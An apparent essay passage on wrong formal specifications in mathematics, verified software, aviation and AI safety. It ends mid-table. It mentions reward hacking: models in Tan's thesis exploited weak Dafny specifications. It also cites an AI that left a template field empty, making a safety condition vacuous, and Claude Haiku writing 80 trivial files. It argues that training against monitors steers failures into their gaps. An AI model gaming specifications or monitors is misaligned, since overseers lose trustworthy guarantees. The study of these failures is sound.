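Most of these methods rely on AI models, which may misread a statement in the same way. Two judges that each miss one error in ten together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same errors.

The evidence so far is closer to the second case. An expert read 72 translations that the GPT-5.2 agent had written and GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, had accepted. The expert found three unfaithful. Gemini-2.5-Pro had accepted all three and rejected two others, both of which were faithful. The numbers are small, but Zhang and colleagues also cite research showing that different language models make correlated errors, and they do not treat agreement between judges as independent confirmation.

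Human reviewers can miss the same errors as AI judges. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges, but rearranging its terms can change the sum. Mathlib's `HasSum` requires the same sum in every order, which excludes this series. Aristotle used `HasSum` in a hypothesis where the textbook required only ordinary convergence, so its theorem covered fewer series. Both AI judges and two of the three human reviewers accepted the translation, and the error was found later by a check in Lean.

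The translator may also have a reason to mislead. A system rewarded for proofs benefits from statements that are easy to prove, and a misaligned system might weaken a specification on purpose. A model can also produce trivial formalizations without any such motive. The contributor who asked Claude to review problem 7 had earlier told a smaller model, Claude Haiku, to formalize 80 problems in one go. It wrote 80 files with trivial content, confirmed that they compiled, and then stopped.

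The best reply to both worries is that some evidence does not depend on who found it. Zhang and colleagues used such evidence to examine GPT-5.2's rejections of translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the Lean proofs, including those defending its own translations, but a fixed program accepted or rejected them. The program copied each translation unchanged so that Claude could not alter it, required both directions of an equivalence to use their hypothesis, and allowed only Lean's standard axioms. In one case, GPT-5.2 had objected that a product of two swaps was the inverse of the intended permutation, but Lean computed the product and refuted the objection.

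Each kind of certificate leaves a different question for a person:

| What the AI system supplies | What Lean confirms | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample | The formal statement is false | Whether the intended claim is false too |
| A contradiction between the hypotheses | The statement is vacuous | Which hypothesis is wrong |
| A very short proof | The statement is true | Whether the intended claim could be that easy |
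| A proof of equivalence | Two statements are true in the same cases | Whether either one expresses the intended claim |

These questions are usually much easier than judging a whole translation. A reviewer can reject the faulty version of problem 7 just by seeing the set {(0, 1)} and knowing that specialists would not count it. The system that found the set need not be honest, and it may share other blind spots with the translator.

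The reply does not cover errors for which nobody produces a certificate. Zhang and colleagues obtained Lean certificates for 15 of the 54 rejections they examined, so the other 39 still depended on somebody's judgement. A dishonest system cannot forge a counterexample, but it can withhold one or choose an error that is hard to expose. An auditor's report of no errors is therefore stronger evidence that there are none if the auditor had a good reason to look, such as a reward for each error it can demonstrate.

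Lean also cannot settle some disagreements. According to the AI review, GPT-5.2 gave a mathematically wrong reason for nine of its rejections. Lean refuted four of these reasons. Refuting two more would have required a theorem that Mathlib lacks. The remaining three concerned whether a definition in Lean matched the one in the textbook, which can only be settled by reading both.

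## Wrong specifications in verified software

In software, a wrong specification may go unnoticed until the program does something nobody wanted. But programmers have an advantage over mathematicians, because they can run the program and see what it does.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. As *MutDafny* (2025) explains, the programmer writes the specification next to the code, and Dafny tries to prove automatically that the code meets it. A precondition, marked `requires`, has to hold when a method starts, and a postcondition, marked `ensures`, has to hold when it finishes. Someone who wants to sort a list of up to a million whole numbers might write:

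```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  requires |a| <= 1000000
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires that no number in the output `b` be larger than a later one. This method ignores its input and returns an empty list, which contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the code verifies. The specification fails to require that `b` contain the same numbers as `a`, each the same number of times. One more line fixes this:

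```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

The precondition limits the guarantee, since the proof doesn't cover longer lists. Dafny makes sure that other verified Dafny code never calls `Sort` with a list that is too long, but it can't check a caller written in another language. (If no list could meet the precondition, the specification would be vacuous.)

The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the environment, which the specification often omits. For example, the computer must have enough memory, and the compiler must translate the method correctly. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) warns that if a verifying compiler silently generates wrong code, the program loses its guarantee, and neither verification nor code review will catch the error.

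*DafnyCert* (2026) presents a way to detect weak postconditions by having Dafny prove that the specification allows at most one output for each input. The first version of `Sort` fails this test because, for the input [2, 1], it allows [1, 2], the empty list and [7]. The repaired version passes, but so would a specification that wrongly required descending order, since it also allows only one output. A good specification can also fail the test, such as one for sorting customer records by age that lets customers of the same age appear in any order.

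### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or machines crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. The systems were IronFleet, written in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, written in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq).

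| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its saved data before it had safely written the new copy |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

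The last row is impressive because the team's search lasted more than eight months and specifically targeted protocol bugs. They found 12 bugs in the corresponding components of four unverified systems, in a sample of one year's bug reports. The proofs seem to have worked where they applied.

The IronFleet error resembles the one in `Sort`. Suppose a client asks the server to add 1 to a counter, and the network delivers the request twice. The counter should still rise by only 1. IronFleet's code discarded duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the code no longer discarded them, and the program still passed verification.

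IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission. They had promised "linearizability", which, as they understood it, doesn't include protection against duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues still count the omission as a bug, because applications generally expect that protection. "Linearizability", like "density" in Erdős problem 741, had more than one reasonable meaning.

The other faulty specification was in an example program for Chapar. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded", and anyone who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The program was supposed to check this, but after confirming that the post said "Uploaded", it checked that the post wasn't empty, which could never fail.

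Neither specification error made the existing systems misbehave, but both would have let a future bug pass verification. *DafnyCert* reports that a later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and that each bug allowed an incorrect program to verify.

### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware. Its developers wrote an abstract specification, a more detailed executable one and the C code, then proved that each version behaves as the one above it allows. The first of these proofs led them to make about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. Roughly half of the changes fixed bugs in algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier.

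The seL4 team adjusted both the abstract specification and the description they were checking against it until the two agreed, so the specification was not a fixed standard. This is a good way to remove errors that occur in only one of them, but it can't reveal something that both leave out. seL4's overview of its proofs acknowledges that users may have expectations that the proved properties do not capture.

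A theorem about covering systems is true whatever computer people use, but a theorem about a kernel is useful only if the machine behaves as the proof assumes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the team takes for granted:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code bring the kernel into a consistent initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
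- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which they could.

The team knows that the last assumption is false. For example, a program may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes, which the model doesn't include. The proof therefore covers only the channels in the model.

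In the terms of guaranteed-safe AI, these assumptions are mostly gaps in the world model. The seL4 team argues, much as Ammann does, that listing them explicitly is an advantage because people can examine a few items instead of thousands of lines of code. The team also thinks that anyone worried about the proof should worry about the assumptions instead, since they are much more likely to cause trouble.

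The formal model of the hardware can itself be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long. The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal RISC-V processor model that the proof relies on.

### Bugs found in 2026

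lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. Lean (2026) announced that the AI had passed the test suite and "proved the code correct". One of the main theorems, in its April version, states that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original data back.

A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, although they compress nothing. Lean-zip passes zlib's tests, which is some evidence that it is not such a trivial solution. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker would send a file made another way.

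kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an independent test. Its author removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip and had a Claude agent attack the code by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find that a 156-byte file could crash the archive reader by claiming to contain several exabytes of data. The archive reader had no specification at all. The agent also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use. The developers' claim was accurate for the part they had proved, but a user who opened an archive also relied on the other parts.

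In cryptography, the developer and an outside critic disagree about whether the verified code has bugs. Karthikeyan Bhargavan works at Cryspen, which develops the cryptographic library libcrux and earlier helped to develop HACL\*, another such library. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes that in nine years of use the HACL\* team twice found errors in the library's specifications, while users more often found bugs in the unverified code around the verified part. Bhargavan stated in February that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

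*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine are in unverified code, and the other four are in verified specifications and proofs. One of those four is a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys. Kobeissi kept revising the paper until June, so Bhargavan may not have taken all four into account in his statement.

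The developer and the critic at least agree that most known bugs lie outside the proofs, as Fonseca and colleagues had found. Specifications are relatively easy to get right in cryptography, because its algorithms have published standards with official test values.

A translation can introduce errors as well. libcrux's developers write code in Rust, and a tool called hax translates it into F\*, the language they use to prove it correct. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies several ways the translated program can differ from the original. A proof about the translation may then not apply to the code that runs.

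### Specifications written by AI

The seL4 team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (July 2026) reported that several language models could prove four fairly intricate properties of a decompression table in about 20 minutes. As proofs become easier to produce, people will want AI to write the specifications too.

CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming problems in Lean. For each problem, an AI system receives an English description, writes a formal specification, and must prove it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. The system then writes a program and must prove that it meets the reference specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used three AI agents to examine all the problems and concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably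 wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed these findings and accepted all of them.

That is about 50%, compared with 22% for the theorems in AnnalsChallenge. An earlier search by automatic testing had flagged only 18 of CLEVER's entries.

Pitfalls of writing in Lean caused 48 of the 80 cases. For example, 15 specifications used "and" where they needed "if … then". This mistake turns "if the list is nonempty, the result is its largest element" into "the list is nonempty and the result is its largest element", which no program can satisfy for an empty list.

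Errors like this one block the proof, but others do not. The Claude agent wrote programs for 34 of the flawed specifications and proved that the programs met them. So for 21% of the benchmark, a valid proof did not establish the intended requirement, although the program may have been right anyway. In the frozen sample from *Formal Conjectures*, only 3% of the statements were weaker than intended, or 10% including the minor shifts in meaning.

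The agents' own specifications were apparently better than the human ones:

| Model | Valid specification on the first run | Valid in at least one run | Proved equivalent to the reference in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 98.8% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5% | 93.2% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.2% | 87.0% | 28.6% |

However, the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, and Sosso and colleagues systematically inspected only Claude's work. The first column is also closer to what a user would get from a single attempt.

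The last column is much lower mainly because so many reference specifications were wrong. In 13 other cases, the English description had more than one defensible reading, often because it didn't specify what should happen for unusual inputs. The equivalence test can also be too lenient, because CLEVER treats any two specifications that no program can satisfy as equivalent. Claude passed the test twice this way.

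According to Sosso and colleagues, VERINA is the only other benchmark that covers the whole path in Lean from English to a verified program. It first uses an AI prover to check whether a specification is too weak or too strong. The prover rarely settles the question, so VERINA usually falls back on running tests. Testing doesn't require a proof of equivalence, but it can cover only some of the possible inputs.

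*Vero* (2026) extends this kind of evaluation to larger programs. Its audit found 38 defective specifications in 9 of the 43 released tasks. In one task, one specification requires a decoder to reject every character between "9" and "A", and another requires it to accept "=", which is in that range. The audit looks for specifications that contradict each other, that nothing can satisfy, or that the reference program violates. All of these errors make a specification too strong. The audit would not flag the faulty version of `Sort`, because a correct sorting program satisfies it.

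Weak specifications also affect how models learn. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT thesis supervised by Max Tegmark, Tan (2026) trained open models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because models exploited weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had expected provers to do this. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model respond to the verifier's messages over several turns, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

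Businesses face the same difficulty with written policies. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks translate a company's policy into logical rules and test a chatbot's answers against them. Suppose a shop accepts returns "within 30 days", meaning 30 days from delivery. If the translated rule counts from the date of purchase, the system will reject correct answers. The system also translates each answer into logic, and it can get that translation wrong too. Anyone measuring its accuracy has to compare its verdicts with the original policy, not with the translated rules.

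### Safety conditions with nothing to check

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, had AI write Dafny specifications for PocketFlow, a small framework through which AI agents take actions. Each specification had to pass three checks before the final proof:

1. Dafny must be able to parse it and check its types.
2. Verification must fail when the main content of the proof is missing.
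3. Verification must fail when the proof contains a deliberate modelling error.

The safety conditions followed a fixed template, and one of the two applications tested had data that matched no field in the template. When the AI could see the application's code, it detected the mismatch and left the template's field empty, which made the safety condition about that field vacuous.

For example, a specification might require every file on the list of files read to be in a permitted folder. If the specification never adds a file to the list, the list stays empty and the condition is true whatever the agent reads. The faulty specification passed all three checks, and Dafny completed the proof. The checks couldn't detect the empty field because they tested a different part of the proof.

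When the AI could not see the code, it used the template's field to represent the application's own data, and the condition was not vacuous. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety condition applies to something in at least one state the system can reach. They made only four runs, but the case shows that a specification can pass a vacuity check and still contain a vacuous safety condition.

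### Testing the program and the specification

Almost any test would expose the faulty `Sort`. A tester who enters [3, 1, 2] and gets back an empty list can see that something is wrong without reading Dafny. Mathematicians can test a definition on examples, but they can't run a theorem and check its output.

However, ordinary tests can't reveal a wrong specification if the program itself behaves correctly. IronFleet handled duplicate requests properly, so testing it would not have shown that its specification did not require this. One can test a specification by breaking the program on purpose and checking whether it still verifies. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that does this by disabling random pieces of code. It needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average to rediscover the missing requirement, depending on the function they chose. *MutDafny* applies a similar idea to Dafny programs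 in general.

Existing tests can also serve as the specification. *Pre-QED* (2026) uses fuzz harnesses, short programs that feed generated inputs to a library. The proof shows that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, makes no memory errors and passes any checks in the harness. Nobody has to write a separate formal specification, but the proof covers only the ways the harness uses the library.

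Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of protocol bugs to redundancy. An error in the verified code goes undetected only if the specification or the verifier has a matching error. Matching errors are unlikely when people write the code and the specification separately, but more likely when one AI model writes the code, the specification and the tests.

A second, independently written version can reveal some of these errors. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents built two verified checkers for each file format. Disagreements between the checkers exposed errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but the two could still share a mistake in their specifications. Independent reviewers also supplied concrete counterexamples and found specification errors that the agents' own tests had missed.

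*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes a restaurant's payment system, which has to keep the till, the card terminal and the payment processor in agreement. One audit ran the code against an emulator, a program that imitates an outside system. The emulator contained the same misreading as the code, so the audit could not detect the error.

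## Whether mathematics is the easiest case for formal specification

The record in mathematics suggests a pessimistic argument about safety specifications for AI systems:

1. Mathematicians have exact concepts, a shared library of reviewed definitions, and expert readers.
2. Their formal statements are still often wrong.
3. People who specify what a safe AI system may do lack these advantages.
4. Therefore, their specifications will be wrong at least as often.

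Claim 2 is well supported for research mathematics, since specialists had misstated 22% of the theorems in AnnalsChallenge even after careful review. Claim 3 is true of only some requirements. Nobody has an exact definition of harm, but a speed limit is as exact as anything in a mathematics textbook. Engineers can also make a rule stricter than necessary, or change the machine until a simple rule is enough.

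### Exact concepts and the Liquid Tensor Experiment

In 2020 Peter Scholze challenged users of proof assistants to verify a theorem about "liquid" vector spaces that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. Scholze could not keep all the objects in the proof in mind at once and thought readers would have the same trouble. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists finished a Lean proof in July 2022. The project's leaders describe their methods in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023).

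The formal theorem takes only a few lines. It states that `Ext i (ℳ_{p'} S) V ≅ 0` whenever i is positive, which means that these Ext groups each contain only one element. The theorem closely resembles the published version, but it depends on several thousand definitions. Commelin and Topaz note that malicious contributors could have defined every Ext group as 0, which would make the theorem trivial. An accidental error could have had the same effect.

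Nobody can prove that a definition matches what a mathematician has in mind. The team instead collected facts that should hold if the definitions are right. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* explains these facts to readers who hardly know Lean. For example, Ext¹ of the integers modulo n with themselves should again be the integers modulo n. When n = 2, this group has two elements, so a definition that always gives 0 fails the test, though many other wrong definitions would pass.

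The evidence for the real numbers is much stronger. The team proved that Lean's real numbers form an ordered field in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and that any other field with these properties is an exact copy of them. Baanen (2025) points out in *Redoing definitions in the Lean Mathematical Library* that there are several constructions and a library has to pick one. They all lead to the same result, so a reader who accepts the properties can ignore how Lean constructs the numbers.

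No theorem singles out one definition of harm. People do not agree on which properties harm must have, let alone on a list that only one definition satisfies. Two careful definitions can lead to different verdicts on a real case, and no proof would show which is right.

Mathematicians' everyday language is less exact than the example of the real numbers suggests. Commelin and Topaz mention assumptions that a whole community leaves unwritten, such as "all rings are commutative", and terms whose meanings change over time. Hassler Whitney's book on geometric integration calls a function smooth if it has a continuous derivative, while most authors today require derivatives of every order. Each of these meanings is still exact, so choosing the wrong one is a definite mistake that a specialist can point out.

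The shared library also helps less in research than in textbook exercises. Kevin Buzzard recalled in Nowak's chat thread that the concrete core of Scholze's proof, about eight pages, took the Liquid Tensor team six months. The remaining ten lines of the proof took over a year because they needed Ext groups, which Lean did not yet have. Buzzard has always opposed trusting AI to formalize definitions.

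Most of the theorems that Browning and colleagues chose needed no new definitions, so mathematicians' many errors can't come mainly from working at the edge of what their library can express. Long statements and unwritten conventions are a likelier explanation. A simple safety rule would avoid the problem of length, but engineers have unwritten conventions too, so the rule could still be misformalized.

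### A theorem about groups and a rule against harm

In the theorem "every group with a prime number of elements is cyclic", a group is a set with an operation that satisfies three conditions. If two people disagree about whether something is a group, one of them has made a mistake. But people may disagree about whether a robot has followed the rule "the household robot never harms anyone" even when they know all the facts. If the robot refuses to pour a drink for an alcoholic who had earlier asked it to refuse, some people would call this harm and others would call it help. Dalrymple and colleagues describe "harm" as vague for this reason, and see similar trouble in rules against lying or in favour of following instructions.

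The theorem about groups is also true whatever happens in the physical world, but whether the robot follows its rule depends on what its actions cause. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the risk this adds, which remains even if the specification is perfect. If a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guarantee drops to 37%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an ε of one in a million.

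An AI system may also search for actions that satisfy the wording of a specification but not the intention behind it. Provers do the same with theorems, but people can read the resulting proof before they rely on it. A robot that finds a loophole may act on it without any such check.

Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this pressure by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely. "Cause as little harm as possible" always rewards further optimization, but "burn people with a probability below one in a million" stops doing so once the robot is below the limit. The robot still has other goals, however, so it has a reason to do anything that speeds up its cooking and that the specification does not forbid.

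### Rules that are stricter than necessary

Ammann's defence of conservative specifications is the best reason to think that safety could be easier to specify than mathematics. A specification protects people if every behaviour it permits is one that people would accept, even if it also forbids many acceptable behaviours, so nobody has to find the exact boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

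Mathematicians can also prove more than they intended, but a statement that is too strong may be false. One of the Annals theorems in Browning and colleagues' collection gives an upper bound with a factor of log ℓ. When ℓ = 1 the bound is 0, but the bounded quantity is positive, so the printed theorem is false. Engineers whose machine can't meet a requirement in one odd case can redesign the machine or switch it off in that case. Open problems allow even less freedom. A disproof also counts as an answer, so the formal statement can be neither stronger nor weaker than the original question.

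A rule can seem conservative and still permit harm. To prevent burns, a robot's developer might require that no surface within anyone's reach be hotter than 40 °C. This rule is so strict that the robot could hardly carry a pan, yet it still permits burns from steam, which is not a surface. To know that the rule permits only acceptable behavior, the developer has to know every way in which people can get burned.

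A stricter rule also protects people only if it is safe for the machine to do nothing. On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain, with a tailwind. Two of its means of slowing down are the spoilers, panels on the wings that press the plane onto the runway, and the thrust reversers. Both are dangerous in the air, so the software allowed them only under these conditions:

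| System | Condition |
|---|---|
| Spoilers | Both main landing gears carry weight, or the wheels on both turn faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both main landing gears carry weight |

These conditions are a strict version of "only on the ground". The plane touched down on its right gear, and neither system came on until the left gear followed nine seconds and about 750 metres later. The plane ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, and two people died. It had also landed too fast, and water on the runway made braking harder. According to Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, the software correctly implemented its requirements. The requirements were designed to prevent the use of the spoilers and reversers in flight, but they did not adequately address the risk of running out of runway.

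### Requirements for aircraft

Aviation regulators do have shared definitions and expert readers, and they manage without a general definition of harm. US rules define a catastrophic failure as one that prevents continued safe flight and landing. Such failures have to be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean about one in a billion per hour of flight. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains where this number could come from:

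- 100 planes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours altogether.
- Each plane has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failures each, or 100 in all.
- If none of these failures is to happen during the life of the fleet, each may occur at most about once in 10⁹ hours.

Engineers then work out what each part of the plane must do. The software guidelines, DO-178B at the time, are mostly for checking whether a program meets the resulting requirements. Rushby writes in *Aircraft Software Certification* that the guidelines are "about correctness, not safety".

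The guidelines seem to work for the code. Rushby reports that essentially all failures of flight software come from improper requirements and none from programming errors. Daniels found the same pattern in most of the incidents in a published collection. These findings agree with experience with verified software and show that experts with decades of practice still write wrong requirements. They don't show how often, because neither author knows how many requirements were right.

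Rushby gives a rough estimate of how often the most critical software has a dangerous flaw. He distinguishes correct software, which meets its written requirements, from "perfect" software, which meets the requirements that people should have written. If p is the probability that a program is imperfect and q is the probability that an imperfect program fails, then the probability of failure is at most p × q. Rushby supposes that the most critical software fails about once in 10⁷ hours and that extensive testing keeps q below 10⁻³. That would put p at around 10⁻⁴, or one program in 10,000.

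This estimate is far below any error rate in mathematics, but it is probably too optimistic. Rushby himself cites an accident and several incidents involving faulty software. If those programs were in the most critical class, then at the estimated rate one would expect several bad ones only among tens of thousands of such programs. The estimate also counts only flaws that endanger a flight, while the audits in mathematics counted every mismatch.

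Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, both authors noted that no airliner had crashed in passenger service because of a software error. In each of those crashes, one sensor gave a faulty reading, and the flight-control software, whose design allowed it to act on a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down in response.

Rushby attributes aviation's good record partly to conditions outside the guidelines. Investigators study every accident, and their findings go into later standards. Passenger planes are also fundamentally alike, with major changes only every 10 or 20 years. AI developers replace their models within months, so the lessons from one system may not apply to the next.

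### Short rules can be wrong too

NASA's requirements tool FRET accepts a restricted form of English and translates it into logic. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) used it on four systems, including the software that controls an aircraft engine. Collins Aerospace supplied 14 requirements in ordinary English. After discussions with the company's experts and a study of 20 test cases, the researchers had 42 requirements. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) reports that the company told them the tool "forces you to think about the actual meaning". Formalizing Erdős problem 978 also forced people to think about what the problem actually meant.

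One of the 42 looks like this:

```
if ((sensorfaults) & (trackingPilotCommands))
  Controller shall satisfy (controlObjectives)
```

The requirement that the engine meet its objectives under a sensor fault doesn't mention timing, so FRET assumes "eventually". An engine that meets its objectives an hour later would comply, though a pilot might expect it to meet them throughout the fault. The engineers may have wanted some delay, since a controller needs time to settle. But a reader has to know the convention, just as a reader of Lean has to know that subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0.

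Another of the systems is a robotic arm that grasps spent rocket stages in orbit. One of its 20 requirements is that the position of the vehicle (SV) never equal the position of the target (TGT):

```
SV shall always satisfy !(position(SV) = position(TGT))
```

This rule translates the English faithfully. But if its purpose is to prevent a collision, and `position` refers to the centre of each object, it is much too weak, because solid objects collide long before their centres meet. Other requirements may cover this. Although a one-line rule is easy to read, reading it doesn't reveal what it leaves out.

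### Making the system fit the specification

Railways have the best record with formal requirements. In the B method, developers write a specification in logic and set theory and turn it into code in steps, proving each step correct. For the driverless Paris metro line 14, they wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of code. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that nobody had found a bug since the proof was complete, in testing or in more than 20 years of operation. "Bug" may refer only to departures from the specification, but someone would probably have noticed a seriously wrong specification in that time.

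According to Leuschel's *Programming in B* (2024), around 100 metro lines use an Alstom system that relies on the B method. The European standard for railway software recommends formal methods for critical functions (*Software is infrastructure*, 2025).

A metro company has an advantage over mathematicians and the developers of household robots because it controls much of the world that its specification describes. Trains run on closed tracks and can't swerve. When the software can't confirm that it is safe to continue, it can usually stop the train, which a plane in flight can't do safely.

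Developers of AI systems can sometimes simplify a requirement in a similar way. Nobody knows how to define "pedestrian" formally, so developers can't specify exactly what a car's neural network should recognize. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the whole car's behavior instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object. This specification doesn't need the word "pedestrian", although the car still has to detect the object.

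Another option is a monitor, a simple program that watches a complicated one and, if the complicated one breaks a safety rule, makes other systems ignore its output. Suppose that the complicated program fails dangerously on one flight in 10,000, and that the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Rushby explains that we can multiply these numbers because the complicated program's failures don't depend on whether the monitor is perfect. The combined risk is then at most one in 10 million per flight.

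This calculation no longer works if developers train an AI system until it satisfies the monitor. If the monitor's rule has a gap, such training tends to steer the system's failures into that gap. In the worst case, the system fails on every flight if the monitor is imperfect, and the risk returns to 1 in 1,000. Nothing steers an autopilot's failures toward gaps in its monitor, so aviation's experience with monitors carries over only partly to AI.

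### From memory safety to deception

The pessimistic argument therefore applies to some safety requirements much more than to others:

| Requirement | Do people share an exact definition? | What must the world model cover? | Does a stricter rule help? | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Yes | The compiler and hardware | Yes | No |
| No login without valid credentials | Yes | Also who holds the credentials | Yes | Hardly |
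| Limits on speed, force or location | Yes, once somebody has chosen the numbers | Sensors and motors | Yes, if stopping is safe | Only to the choice of limits |
| No collisions | Mostly | Also how other people move | Often | Partly |
| No harm | No | Bodies, minds and society | Rarely | Yes |
| No deception | No | Also what the listener will infer | Hardly | Yes |

A program is memory-safe if it never uses memory that it has no right to use. Developers can define this once for a programming language and apply the definition to every program written in it, so it gets far more use than most definitions in Mathlib. Such specifications should be wrong less often than formal statements of research theorems. Security requirements are harder to specify when they depend on a list of everything an attacker might do. For example, seL4's proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in its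 model.

The likely mistake in specifying physical limits is choosing the wrong limit or overlooking a hazard. "The robot arm never pushes with more than 50 newtons" is easy to formalize in a proof assistant, but somebody has to know whether 50 newtons can injure a child. Developers can use tests and accident records to find out, and can set a lower limit, such as 20 newtons, to be cautious. Collision avoidance is harder to specify because it also depends on how other people behave, and a car that stops to be safe may cause a crash behind it.

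Specifying harm involves all the disadvantages at once. The term has disputed cases, the world model has to include people, and a strict rule may itself cause harm. For example, a medical adviser that never recommends a risky treatment will let some patients die. We can soundly infer that harm is harder to specify than mathematics, but not how much harder. The 22% from AnnalsChallenge is not an estimate of how often a definition of harm would be wrong, since people don't agree on what would count as an error.

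Deception is probably even harder to specify. A rule that an AI system may assert only true sentences would allow it to mislead people with carefully chosen truths. A rule against saying anything that might create a false belief would forbid most conversation. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a system must never give advice it believes to be harmful. A similar rule for deception would forbid statements that the system expects to mislead. This avoids having to model every listener correctly, but the verifier would need a reliable way to read the system's beliefs, which is difficult for a neural network that nobody understands.

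## Testing a safety specification by the methods used in mathematics

Suppose a city allows delivery drones only if they stay at least 50 metres from the hospital while their motors run. The rule and all the numbers about it are invented. It should be one of the easier safety requirements to formalize, because it contains a single limit and no disputed concept like harm.

Someone still has to decide whether height counts towards distance. A drone hovering 60 metres above the hospital roof is 60 metres from it in a straight line, but 0 metres away on a map. Suppose the city means distance on the map, because it worries about things falling on people.

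### The rule as a formula

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In linear temporal logic (LTL), time passes in steps, and the letters G, F, X and U stand for "always", "eventually", "at the next step" and "until". The drone rule becomes `G (motors → far)`, where `motors` and `far` are each true or false at every step. Signal temporal logic (STL) handles measured quantities over continuous time and lets the writer limit an operator to an interval of time. For a half-hour flight, the rule is `G[0,1800] (motors → distance ≥ 50)`, with time in seconds.

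*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation* (2026) describes a real flight under a similar formula. A language model translated an English search-and-rescue task into STL, including an "always" operator that required the drone to stay out of every no-fly zone for 60 seconds. The drone completed the task.

In Lean one can write the hospital rule out in full:

```
def Safe (x : ℝ → Plane) (on : ℝ → Prop) (H : Set Plane) : Prop :=
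  ∀ t ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1800, on t → ∀ p ∈ H, 50 ≤ dist (x t) p
```

Here `x t` is the drone's position on the map at time t, `on t` means its motors are running at that time, and H is the set of points the hospital covers. At every moment of the flight, if the motors are running, every point of the hospital is at least 50 metres from the drone.

### Five wrong versions

Each version below contains an error that mathematicians have made. Suppose the hospital is an 80 by 40 metre rectangle and the drone flies at 20 metres per second.

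| Version | What changes in the formula | Which drones a verifier would certify |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | `on t → 0 ≤ d t - 50`, where `d t` is the distance in whole metres | All of them |
| Take-off | Two added assumptions: `on 0 ∧ h 0 = 0` and `∀ t, on t → 0 < h t` | All of them |
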